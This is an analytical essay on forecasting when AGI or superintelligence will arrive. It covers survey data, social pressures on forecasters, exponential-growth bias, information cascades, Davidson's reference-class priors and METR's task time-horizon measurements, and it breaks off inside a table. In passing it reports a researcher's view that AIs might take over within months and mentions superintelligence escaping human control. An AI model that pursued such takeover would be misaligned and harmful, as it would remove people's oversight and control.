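The computer scientist Cal Newport objects more to the lack of an explanation for why superintelligence would arrive than to the lack of a definition. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, from late 2025, he imagines a speaker lecturing a bioethics conference on fences for cloned tyrannosaurs. The audience would first want to know why anyone expects cloned tyrannosaurs. Newport thinks that people who had spent years asking what would happen *if* superintelligence arrived began asking, after ChatGPT, what would happen *when* it did, without having gained a reason for the change. In his view, the claim that AI will build better AI only obscures the lack of an explanation, because nobody knows how to make a system that could start the process.

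Newport is right that people who believe in short timelines should explain how AI would get from its current abilities to the ones they predict, but some of the essay's evidence is out of date. Newport wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond basic demonstrations. By November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, had found that public models could complete some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time. This doesn't prove that AI can take over AI research, but measurements can overturn either Newport's claim or the opposing one.

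Steven, a reader who replied to Newport's essay, researches the safety of superintelligence and doubts that language models will lead to it. Steven agrees with Newport that superintelligence is not coming within five years but rejects the conclusion that people should stop discussing it. In Steven's version of the analogy, tens of thousands of experts are spending billions of dollars on cloning a tyrannosaur and disagree mainly about whether it will take five years or fifteen, so a talk about fences would be sensible. Steven puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at about 50% and regards anything from 20% to 80% as reasonable. Another reader answered that such estimates seem to rest mostly on "vibes" and that similar expectations for self-driving cars had mostly not been met by the early 2020s. That is a fair criticism of the 50% estimate, but it applies equally to anyone who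 is sure that the chance is close to zero. Newport's essay gives no probability, so readers can't tell whether Newport would disagree with someone who said 20%.

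## How social pressure changes what people say about timelines

People sometimes give timelines that they would not have reached from the evidence alone. They may keep quiet about a forecast that sounds strange, repeat their colleagues' forecast, or prefer a date that suits their funders. These pressures exist whether advanced AI is near or far, and they make some stated timelines shorter and others longer, so a listener who corrects for only one of these effects will be misled.

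### How unusual a short timeline is

A short timeline is a minority view among the general public. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of 1,026 Swedish adults conducted between June and October 2024. Respondents said whether they expected AI to bring about each of six developments and, if so, when.

| Development | Expect it at some point | Expect it within ten years |
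|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 83% | 57% |
| Very large rise in unemployment | 41% | 28% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 40% | 20% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 39% | 28% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 34% | 10% |
| AI does all jobs as well as humans | 28% | 13% |

About one in eight Swedes expected AI to do every job as well as a human within ten years, so anyone who raised the idea at dinner would probably be outnumbered.

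Almost 72% said that AI would never do all jobs as well as humans, but some of them may still have thought it possible, because they had to choose between "will" and "will not". Someone who saw a 40% chance would reasonably have picked "will not". The wording also resembles the question about occupations that drew very late dates from AI researchers. Only a quarter of the people invited took part, and the answers are two years old.

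Fors Connolly and colleagues found that, among respondents who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, those who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly gave slightly later dates for it, and older people gave somewhat earlier ones. Both correlations were weak.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Among AI researchers, the stigma came instead from the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after researchers had promised too much. Many who remembered those periods came to see a long timeline as the scientifically respectable one. In 2018 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, both said that AGI was nowhere close. By 2023 Hinton was giving a range of 5 to 20 years, and had left Google to speak more freely about AI's dangers. He may have changed his mind because the technology had changed a great deal by then. But his reason for leaving suggests that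 even an eminent researcher can feel constrained by an employer.

Some people who expect AI soon say that their acquaintances privately expect it sooner than they admit. In an informal online poll of people who follow AI forecasting, respondents' own models gave notably earlier dates than the forecasts they settled on after considering what others thought. The poll is weak evidence, because respondents chose to take part and adjusting towards other people's views is often sensible. But it does show how a group's stated forecasts can be later than the ones its members worked out themselves. Suppose five people each calculate that AGI is 10 years away, while the accepted figure is 40. If each of them splits the difference, all five will say 25, and a listener will think they independently reached a number that none of them got from the evidence.

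Fear of being discredited has a similar effect. In 2023, when scientists and company heads were publicly warning that AI might cause human extinction, some people who shared the concern worried that the campaign had succeeded too early. If dangerous AI were more than ten years away, politicians who had staked their reputations on the issue might look foolish by 2028 and would be harder to persuade when the danger was close. People with this worry advised campaigners to say that nobody knew the date and that it could well be more than a decade off. Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things in the meantime, so few people would feel misled. So far AI has kept improving, as they expected. The advice was about how to speak, not about when AI will arrive, and a person who follows it may sound less worried in public than in private.

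A forecaster who names a year also risks losing credibility, whether by missing the date or by revising it. Some readers of *AI 2027* complained that its title would cost the authors their credibility once 2027 arrived. When the authors later said that their timelines had lengthened, critics used that against them. The essay *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* cites the revision as proof that no evidence could count against people like them, since "they just move the timeline and insist that they're still correct."

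Forecasters sometimes move a date to avoid admitting a mistake, but an honest forecast also moves later as years pass without AGI. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each of the next ten years, so the median is at the end of year five. If two years pass without AGI, the eight remaining years are still equally likely, and the median is now at the end of year six. The date is a year later although the forecaster's reasoning is the same. If critics treat every such change as cheating, forecasters learn to avoid dates or to defend old ones for too long.

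### Misjudging exponential growth

A listener may also find a short timeline absurd because people are bad at judging exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) describes the best-known experiment on this, a 1975 study by the psychologists William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria. Participants saw an index of air pollution for 1970 to 1974 (3, 7, 20, 55, 148), either as numbers or as a graph. Some of them then guessed the figure for 1979.

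The index multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so it would reach about 22,000 by 1979. Adding the last annual increase, 93, each year would give about 600. Ninety per cent of the participants gave less than half of the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, summarise the error in a formula. If a series grows by a factor of *e^b* per step, people continue it as if the factor were *αe^(βb)*, where *α* is about 1 and *β* is usually below 0.2. In the pollution example *b* is 1, so a person with a *β* of 0.2 would expect growth of about 22% a year when the true rate is about 170%, and would put the 1979 figure at roughly 400. Giving people more data points did not improve their estimates.

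In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) calls the original study seriously flawed and complains that scientists cited it more and more during the COVID-19 pandemic. He still sees the case as a reminder that even experienced researchers underestimate exponential growth.

Newer experiments also support the basic finding. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended trends on scatterplots. They extended straight lines accurately but often underestimated exponential curves. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021), an experiment run in April 2020, 122 volunteers saw graphs of the first 20 days of five imaginary epidemics and estimated the number of cases on day 30. The correct answers ranged from 2,000 to 10,000. Participants underestimated most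 when the graph had an ordinary scale that ran up to 10,000, which made the early growth look flat. They did much better with a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and were close to the right answer for the slowest-growing epidemic.

Presenting the numbers in other ways also helps. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that people made much smaller errors when they saw a shrinking quantity, such as land per person, instead of a growing one, such as population density. Even then, only about a quarter of those who saw numbers gave statistically correct answers. Education doesn't reliably prevent the bias. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) found it in highly educated people who knew about it.

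Someone who makes this mistake about AI will underestimate progress if the trend continues. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in one year and more than 500-fold in three. But the experimenters could judge answers correct only because they had decided that the growth would continue. Teichman and Zamir point out that real growth often follows an S-shaped curve, and that people frequently disagree about whether a process is exponential. A sceptic who expects the AI trend to flatten may therefore understand exponential growth well.

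People also misjudge the effect of slower growth, which can make a short timeline look more secure than it is. Schonger and Sele's participants vastly underestimated the effect of cutting a growth rate, though less so when they saw doubling times. If the doubling time in the AI example rose from four months to eight, three years of progress would multiply the task length by about 23 instead of 512. A moderate slowdown could therefore delay a forecast event much longer than a believer in short timelines expects.

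Understanding how fast something is growing can change which policies people support. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies run in the United States in March 2020. In one study, people estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the whole period by 46%. Conservatives made this mistake more than liberals did. President Trump was playing down the virus at the time, so political loyalty may have affected people's sense of how fast cases were rising.

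In another study, the researchers told half the participants that cases were doubling every three days and warned that many people wrongly imagine linear growth. This group judged the growth more accurately and supported social distancing more strongly. In the last study, everyone learned the doubling time, but half made their 15-day forecast in three-day steps. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who made a single forecast, and they also supported restrictions more strongly. All the participants were judging a disease already spreading around them, and people who hear an earlier date for a technology that does not yet exist may react quite differently.

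### Pressure towards short timelines

It is easier to raise money for a project that people expect to succeed soon, and this benefits researchers as well as AI companies. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years. He then launched a European research project with a planned budget of more than €1 billion, but no such simulation existed in 2019. Fear of a rival can raise money too. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year programme to build intelligent computers. The programme missed many of its goals, but it alarmed the United States into starting large programmes of its own. Some American computer scientists later said privately that colleagues had exaggerated the Japanese threat to win government support.

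Secrecy makes claims about AI timelines harder to check. Some people who believe in short timelines say they can't give all their reasons, because explaining how to build AGI might help someone build it sooner. This can be a sincere and sensible precaution, much as physicists once had good reason not to discuss atomic weapons openly, but someone with no reasons could say the same thing. People who withhold information can still say how much of their forecast depends on it and explain the rest. Secrecy can also mislead sceptics, who may think there are no good arguments for short timelines because they never hear the best ones.

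Critics also say that the people who talk most about short timelines form a small, insular subculture, whose members quote ever shorter timelines to one another and mistake the resulting excitement for evidence. Their main example is the treatment of Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and argues that language models of the current type will never reach AGI. Some believers in short timelines have ridiculed him on social media by sharing videos of newer models doing what he had apparently said such models could not do. His defenders say that they take his old remarks too literally. If he was wrong about a particular ability, that is a reason to put less trust in his next prediction of that kind. But it doesn't refute his general argument, which newcomers who see only the videos may never hear.

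AI researchers treated critics worse in the past. Hubert Dreyfus recalled that after he attacked the field's methods in 1965, his colleagues at MIT who worked on AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me." Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written an early chatbot, disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point of eating with him in public. By shunning Dreyfus, the field lost a critic who was largely right. More recently, critics of deep learning have been told to offer a better method or keep quiet. This demand also favours short timelines, because a critic can be right that a method won't work and still not know what would.

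The charge of insularity doesn't fit everyone. One safety researcher who doubts that language models will lead to AGI found many people in the field eager to hear the objection, although several newcomers had never come across it. A forecast can also be right even if its promoters have bad incentives. In 2019, one participant in an online argument about inflated timelines expected public enthusiasm for AI to crash. Six years later, they admitted they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects, and said the people promoting it had been right about its importance, whatever their motives.

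### How a group can agree on very little evidence

In an information cascade, people sensibly copy those who spoke before them, and the whole group ends up relying on the evidence of the first few. Suppose AGI is equally likely to come "soon" or "late", and will in fact come late. Each forecaster studies the question alone and forms a private impression with a 70% chance of being right. The forecasters then announce their views one at a time.

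1. The first forecaster has the wrong impression and says "soon".
2. The second also has the wrong impression and says "soon".
3. The third has the correct impression, "late", but has heard two people say "soon". As all three impressions are equally reliable, two against one gives a 70% chance of "soon". The third forecaster says "soon".
4. The fourth also has the impression "late". The fourth knows that the third would have said "soon" either way, and so learns nothing from that statement. This leaves the same two against one, and the fourth says "soon" as well.

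Everyone after that reasons the same way. A hundred people may say "soon" even though about seventy of them privately leaned the other way. Their agreement provides only as much evidence as the first two impressions, which should move a listener from 50% to about 84%. A listener who treats the hundred statements as independent judgments will feel almost certain.

The first two people will both be wrong 9% of the time. If they disagree, the third person in effect starts again. Overall, the group settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time. If 101 people had written down their impressions before hearing anyone else's, the majority would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 times. The group can also settle wrongly on "late" if the early speakers happen to be sceptics. Real people read the same articles and share blind spots, so even secret votes would be less reliable than this.

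Some forecasters know that the people they talk to affect their timelines. A participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* reports a median for superintelligence that is decades away after talking with certain colleagues and less than ten years away after talking with others, including Kokotajlo. Part of that swing may be reasonable, because colleagues pass on arguments as well as pressure. The participant also gives reasons for recently leaning towards earlier dates, including the release of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. But someone who asked for the participant's median just after one of these talks could easily report it as a settled opinion.

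### Alarming and reassuring news

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected the reactions. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Many others remained sceptical. A collection like this can't show how opinion moved overall, because people who have just changed their minds have more reason to write than people who haven't.

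Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, calls such changes "suspiciously asymmetric", arguing that people respond strongly to alarming news and much less to reassuring news. Tadepalli mentions people who wrote that METR's findings made them feel physically ill. Tadepalli had largely endorsed the findings at first, then raised several technical objections on reflection. Naam (2026) offered some reassuring news that month in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes far shorter tasks in real work than popular extrapolations imply.

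Probability theory gives a way to check for this bias. Before a piece of news arrives, a person's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each kind of news is:

probability now = (chance of alarming news × probability after it) + (chance of reassuring news × probability after it)

Someone might give AGI a 40% chance of arriving within five years while waiting for a report that is equally likely to be alarming or reassuring. If alarming news would raise their estimate to 60%, reassuring news should lower it to 20%, so that the average stays at 40%. If reassuring news would instead leave it at 40%, the average is 50%, and they will tend to become more alarmed with each report, however AI is progressing. A sceptic who dismisses every impressive result but welcomes every disappointing one will tend to become less alarmed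 for the same reason.

The two changes don't have to be the same size. If alarming news had a 10% chance, it could raise the forecast from 40% to 76%, as long as reassuring news, with a 90% chance, would lower it to 36%. So a sudden jump after a surprise doesn't prove bias. Lifland and colleagues describe the speed-up that METR found as "very unexpected", so a large change may have been justified. Their timelines had also lengthened before they shortened, which counts in their favour.

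### Questions to put to a forecaster

A listener can recover some of the information that social pressure hides by asking for two probabilities. One is what the person's own analysis gives before considering other people's opinions, and the other is what they believe after considering them. Someone might answer 60% and 25%, or 10% and 40%. The gap shows how much of the stated view comes from other people, though not which number is better, since deferring to others is often wise. If ten people all say 25% and got there mainly by listening to one another, their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten independent estimates would be. The words "short" and "long" are best left out of the question, because each implies that some other view is the normal one.

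The next question is what would change the person's mind. A useful answer includes something that could happen by a certain date and how far it would move the forecast. For example, a believer in short timelines might agree to drop from 50% to 35% if a particular measure of progress stalls for six months, and a sceptic might agree to rise from 5% to 20% if it doesn't. People who can name only evidence that would strengthen their view have probably not thought about how they could be wrong. People who refuse to answer may just fear looking foolish later, so they may be franker in private.

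The listener can check these promises against the person's past forecasts, looking for shifts towards both earlier and later dates and asking what prompted each one. If every shift went the same way, the person may have been slow to accept a real trend, or may be following the mood of the people around them. The listener can also ask how the person responded to the strongest opposing evidence when it came out. Readers can test themselves in the same way by writing down a probability before they open the next big report, along with how far they would move it if the news were good and how far if it were bad.

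## Setting a starting probability before looking at recent AI

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering a particular body of evidence. Here that evidence is what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, so the prior has to come from background knowledge, such as how long people have been trying to build AGI and how long other ambitious technologies took.

Sceptics often argue from a prior without calling it one. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes a "default scepticism" which holds that crazy things rarely happen and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics but doesn't think any of their arguments settles the matter.

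The maxim is correct as a statement about probability, since a claim with a low prior needs strong evidence before anyone should believe it. But strong evidence can look ordinary. In a lottery where players pick six numbers from 49, any given combination has about one chance in 14 million of winning. People still believe a newspaper's report of the winning numbers, because the paper would hardly ever print that exact combination by mistake. The maxim also leaves open how low the prior for AGI is, and people who quote it seldom give a figure.

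### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that before the first day every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is then:

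(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

It is as if the observer had begun with two imaginary trials, one a success and the other a failure.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) applies the rule to AGI. Each year since the Dartmouth conference of 1956 counts as a trial, and about 70 have now passed without success. The chance of AGI in the next year is therefore 1/72, or 1.4%. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure over the next ten years gives 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81, so the chance of AGI within ten years is 10/81, or 12.3%.

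But in 1956 the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of work and a 91% chance of arriving in the first ten. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research projects usually take would have rejected those figures as too high, and the 12.3% is still somewhat too high for the same reason.

Davidson's remedy is to choose a lower chance for the first year. If that chance is 1/*N* and *n* years have failed, the chance of success within the next *m* years is:

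*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. If *N* is 300, the ten-year figure falls to 10/379, or 2.6%.

The formula also shows how much 70 years of failure should lower a forecast. Someone who began with Laplace's 1 in 2 would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving in the first decade and, after 70 years of failure, a 12.3% chance in the next decade. For someone who began with 1 in 1,000, the chance would have fallen only from 0.99% to 0.93%. The failures count heavily against the view that AGI would be easy, but they barely change the forecast of anyone who always thought it would be hard. As Davidson points out, a very low forecast for the next decade has to come from believing from the start that AGI was likely to take many centuries.

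### Choosing what to compare AGI with

Davidson chose the first-year chance by looking at several reference classes, which are groups of cases similar to the one in question. The last column below gives the formula's result for the next ten years.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | 1 in 300 (cautious) to 1 in 50 (optimistic) | 2.6% to 7.8% |
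| High-impact technologies that scientists are trying to build now | Below 1 in 100 | Below 5.6% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | About 4.0% |

Davidson finds the first class the most informative. It contains 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years. A list of successes makes research look more reliable than it is, so the cautious figure allows for that. The second class checks the method, which would be suspect if it predicted revolutionary results from every ambitious laboratory. The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI least. Davidson settled on 1 in 300, with anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 as reasonable, and described all the arguments as fairly weak.

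Many sceptics would instead compare AGI with failed prophecies. If a hundred prophecies have failed, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1/102 chance of coming true. But this class excludes successes by definition. A fair class would also include predictions that sounded absurd and came true. Davidson suggests compiling one from the technologies people predicted between 1850 and 1920, to see how often the wild predictions came true.

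AGI also differs from older goals such as turning lead into gold. Alchemists tried for far longer, with no example to show that it could be done, and few people are still trying. AI research has fast-growing resources, and humans show that general intelligence is possible.

Another comparison is with earlier jumps in economic growth. Farming and industry both transformed the world within roughly the last 10,000 years, which suggests a chance of 1 in 5,000 per year, or 0.2% per decade. Davidson's upper limit for transformative technologies also assumes two such events, but it gives more weight to years with faster technological progress and is almost forty times higher, at 1 in 130 per year.

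An event belongs to many classes at once, and its probability seems to depend on which one we pick. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every theory of probability that tells people how to reason and act. Someone who rejects AGI forecasts as "just more hype" also faces the problem, because they too have picked a class.

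The usual reply is that no single reference class is the right one, so a forecaster should weight several by how closely they resemble AGI. Averaging limits how far a pessimistic class can lower the estimate. If someone puts 90% of the weight on a class that implies no chance of AGI and 10% on Laplace's 12.3%, the average is still 1.2%. To get far below 1%, they would have to be nearly certain that the optimistic classes are irrelevant.

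### Counting effort instead of years

If each calendar year counts as one trial, 1957, when a handful of people worked on AI, counts as much as 2026. Davidson therefore tries counting each 1% increase in total research to date as one trial. This allows for diminishing returns, since another thousand researcher-years of work makes up fewer trials in a large field than in a new one.

Research in a typical field might grow by 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. Davidson estimates 11% for AI, based on the number of published papers. At that rate, one year of AI research counts as about two and a half years of trials in a typical field. The 70 years since 1956 then count as about 174 typical years, and the next ten as about 25. With the same 1-in-300 starting chance, the probability of AGI within ten years is roughly 25 / (300 + 174 + 24), or 5%, about double the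 figure from counting calendar years.

Counting computing power usually raises the starting probability further. Davidson measures growth from one dollar's worth of computing in 1956 to GPT-3, a 2020 language model that cost about $4.6 million to train. Computing also became about 100 billion times cheaper over that period, so the amount bought doubled 59 times. By 2036 it would double another 11 times if the largest training run cost $100 million, or 21 times if it cost $100 billion.

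Davidson treats five doublings of computing power as equal to one doubling of research. This gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 with the lower budget and 13% with the higher one, compared with 4% when each calendar year counts as a trial. The lower budget was an underestimate, since Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million to train.

### Davidson's estimate and the objections to it

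The report gives these probabilities of AGI between 2021 and 2036:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest system's computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All three combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The central figure for computing power is higher than the two above because it also uses estimates of the computation in a human lifetime and in evolution. Some versions of the calculation based on those estimates start counting trials only once computers were powerful enough to have a chance of producing AGI, so they include fewer failures. The combined estimate gives a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible. It also reduces the weight of versions that assigned a high probability to AGI by 2020.

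The start date has a fairly small effect on the estimate. If each calendar year counts as one trial, and the first has a 1-in-300 chance of success, moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of success by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. One could also start the count in 5000 BC, arguing that people have been trying to automate their work since then, which would reduce the chance to 0.2%. But if ancient years count for less because technology advanced so slowly, the chance is about 3%.

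Davidson also calculated that the overall 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Nobody had built such software by the end of 2025, so 4.6% is now the better figure to quote.

One academic reviewer thought the report was the most serious attempt at the question so far but would not have bet money on its conclusions. The reviewer expected others to think of factors Davidson had missed, such as a government hostile to AI or an attack on a country that seemed close to AGI. *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines” (2020)* complains that readers have to search for key assumptions when a mathematical paper scatters them throughout the text.

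The first reviewer also objected to merging many priors into one number, because this hides how unsure the forecaster is and can change a decision. Suppose paying for safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, while not paying is worth 1 either way. Of five equally plausible priors, four imply that AGI is far and one implies that it is near. Paying is then worth 3/5 on average, which is less than 1, so a donor who goes by the average keeps the money. But not paying is the worse choice by 2 if AGI is near, while paying is the worse choice by 1 if it is far, so a donor who wants to limit the worst possible regret pays.

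A reader who replied to *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the report, called the framework "useless" because nobody can say what the "first trial" was or give it a sensible probability. A 1-in-300 chance of AGI in 1956 does mean little by itself, but the same assumption can be restated as a 25% chance of success within 100 years of sustained work, which people can debate sensibly.

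The model also implies that AGI was more likely in the first year than in any later one, although researchers surely had to complete many steps first. Davidson tested versions that require several independent achievements. When the chance of success within 100 years stayed the same, the 4.2% estimate rose to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred, because some probability moved from the early years to later ones.

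The prior's main limitation is that it deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. It is what someone might believe after going into isolation in 1956 and hearing each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term probabilities too high, because the systems of the time were so far from AGI. Given what AI can do in 2026, the prior is now more likely to be too low.

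### What economic history implies

Economic growth gives a separate outside view, which depends on how far back one looks. Output per person in the United States has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years, even as electricity, cars and computers spread. Someone who starts from this record should doubt that AI will make growth suddenly explode.

Economic growth has accelerated over the long run. World output grew by a small fraction of 1% a year for most of the farming era, and by about 3% a year in recent decades. Economists have explained this acceleration with a feedback loop, in which more people had more ideas, those ideas improved technology, and better technology produced more food, which supported more people.

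Growth in such a loop accelerates instead of staying steady. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year, and its growth rate doubles each time the economy doubles in size. The first doubling takes 35 years, the next about 17 and the one after that about 9. All the doublings together take no more than about 70 years, so on paper the economy becomes infinite by then. In reality something would run out first, but growth could become extremely fast before that.

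In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, cites a projection from the long record of economic growth that implies explosive growth will begin between 2043 and 2065. Explosive growth means more than 30% a year, which would double the world economy in under three years. He also cites a second report by Davidson, which found no good reason in economics to dismiss transformative AI this century. Two economists who reviewed that report thought explosive growth much less likely than Davidson did.

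The loop weakened in the twentieth century, when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it if companies could use their profits to add machine workers, which would produce more profits. But this argument assumes AI that can replace human workers, so it is better evidence of what such AI would do than of when it will arrive. Even in the projection Karnofsky cites, explosive growth comes more than ten years from now. Economic history therefore weakens the claim that a transformation is impossible, but gives little reason to raise a ten-year forecast.

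### How much evidence it takes to reach 50%

The 2.6% and 12.3% calculated earlier round to 3% and 12%, which are reasonable low and high priors for AGI within ten years. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. A 3% prior is odds of 3 to 97, so a likelihood ratio of about 32 would raise it to even odds. A 12% prior is odds of 12 to 88, so a ratio of about 7 would be enough. The first row below is the 1-in-300 prior for a five-year period.

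| Prior | Ratio needed to reach 50% | Probability after a ratio of 7 | Probability after a ratio of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (within five years) | 76 | 8% | 30% |
| 3% (within ten years) | 32 | 18% | 50% |
| 12% (within ten years) | 7 | 49% | 81% |

Two people can therefore agree on all the evidence and still end up with probabilities of 18% and 49%. They would do better to argue about their reference classes than about the latest AI model.

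These ratios also show how strong the evidence must be to support a given forecast. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at about 50%, while Davidson's prior for AGI by then was 13%. Moving from 13% to 50% takes a ratio of about 7, if we ignore the difference in definitions. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now have central estimates in the 2030s, according to Sarma and colleagues. Someone who started at 3% for the next ten years would need evidence with a ratio of about 32 to agree with those estimates.

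A single impressive result rarely has a ratio that high, because AI would probably keep producing impressive results even if AGI were decades away. Suppose rapid progress on software tasks has an 80% chance of occurring if AGI is less than ten years away, and a 20% chance otherwise. The ratio is then 4, which raises a 3% prior to 11% and a 12% prior to 35%.

Several weaker pieces of evidence can together be strong, since five independent findings with a ratio of 2 each give a combined ratio of 32. But if five tests measure the same improvement in the same models, they are closer to one finding than to five. Someone who reached 12% partly because computing power is growing quickly also can't count that growth again as a reason to go higher.

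## Measuring how fast AI is improving and how much AI contributes

Forecasters began seriously basing AI timelines on computing power in 2020, when Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. Cotra used "biological anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, and reached a median arrival date of about 2050. Two years later Cotra moved the median to about 2040, and models of this kind now have central estimates in the 2030s.

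Most of the current argument is about two other measurements: the length of the tasks AI can complete, and how much AI speeds up the research that improves it. METR published new figures for both in November 2026.

### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a four-step method for estimating time horizons.

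1. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software, that it can score. The first set had 170 of them, from small steps that take a person a few seconds to projects that take a working day or more.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no such times, it estimates how long a person would need.
3. Each AI attempts every task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
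4. METR fits a logistic curve to each AI's results, showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the AI's time horizon, the curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

*β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, an AI with a 50% time horizon of 27 hours has an 80% chance of completing a task of just under 7 hours and a 20% chance of completing one of 108 hours. An AI's 80% time horizon is therefore much shorter than its 50% one.

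The hours in an AI's time horizon measure how long a task takes a person, not how long the AI can work unattended. An AI with a 27-hour horizon might need only one hour for a task that takes a person 27 hours.

### The latest figures and their precision

The measurements became less precise as AI improved, because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of those 31. Soon afterwards, METR's central estimate for the Anthropic model Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally, although it had already made a forecast from January look much too cautious.

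In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with METR's older estimate of seven months. On the new tasks with checkable answers, the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success.

A rough check gives a slightly slower rate, with the horizon doubling roughly every five months. The longest horizon METR had measured by January 2026 was about 5 hours, for a model released in late 2025, and the check assumes growth from there to 27 hours in about a year. The 5-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison can't overturn METR's estimate, but it is a reason not to treat 3.6 months as exact.

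Outside analysts have mostly confirmed the speed of the trend but found the horizons less certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

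Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether each doubling of task length is equally hard for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long barely differed in difficulty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI systems passed that easier range some time ago. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling, which supports extending the trend, though there is little data on very long tasks.

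### Extending the trend

The time needed to reach a longer horizon is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ 27 hours)

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours and a year is about 2,000.

| Target | Doublings from 27 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
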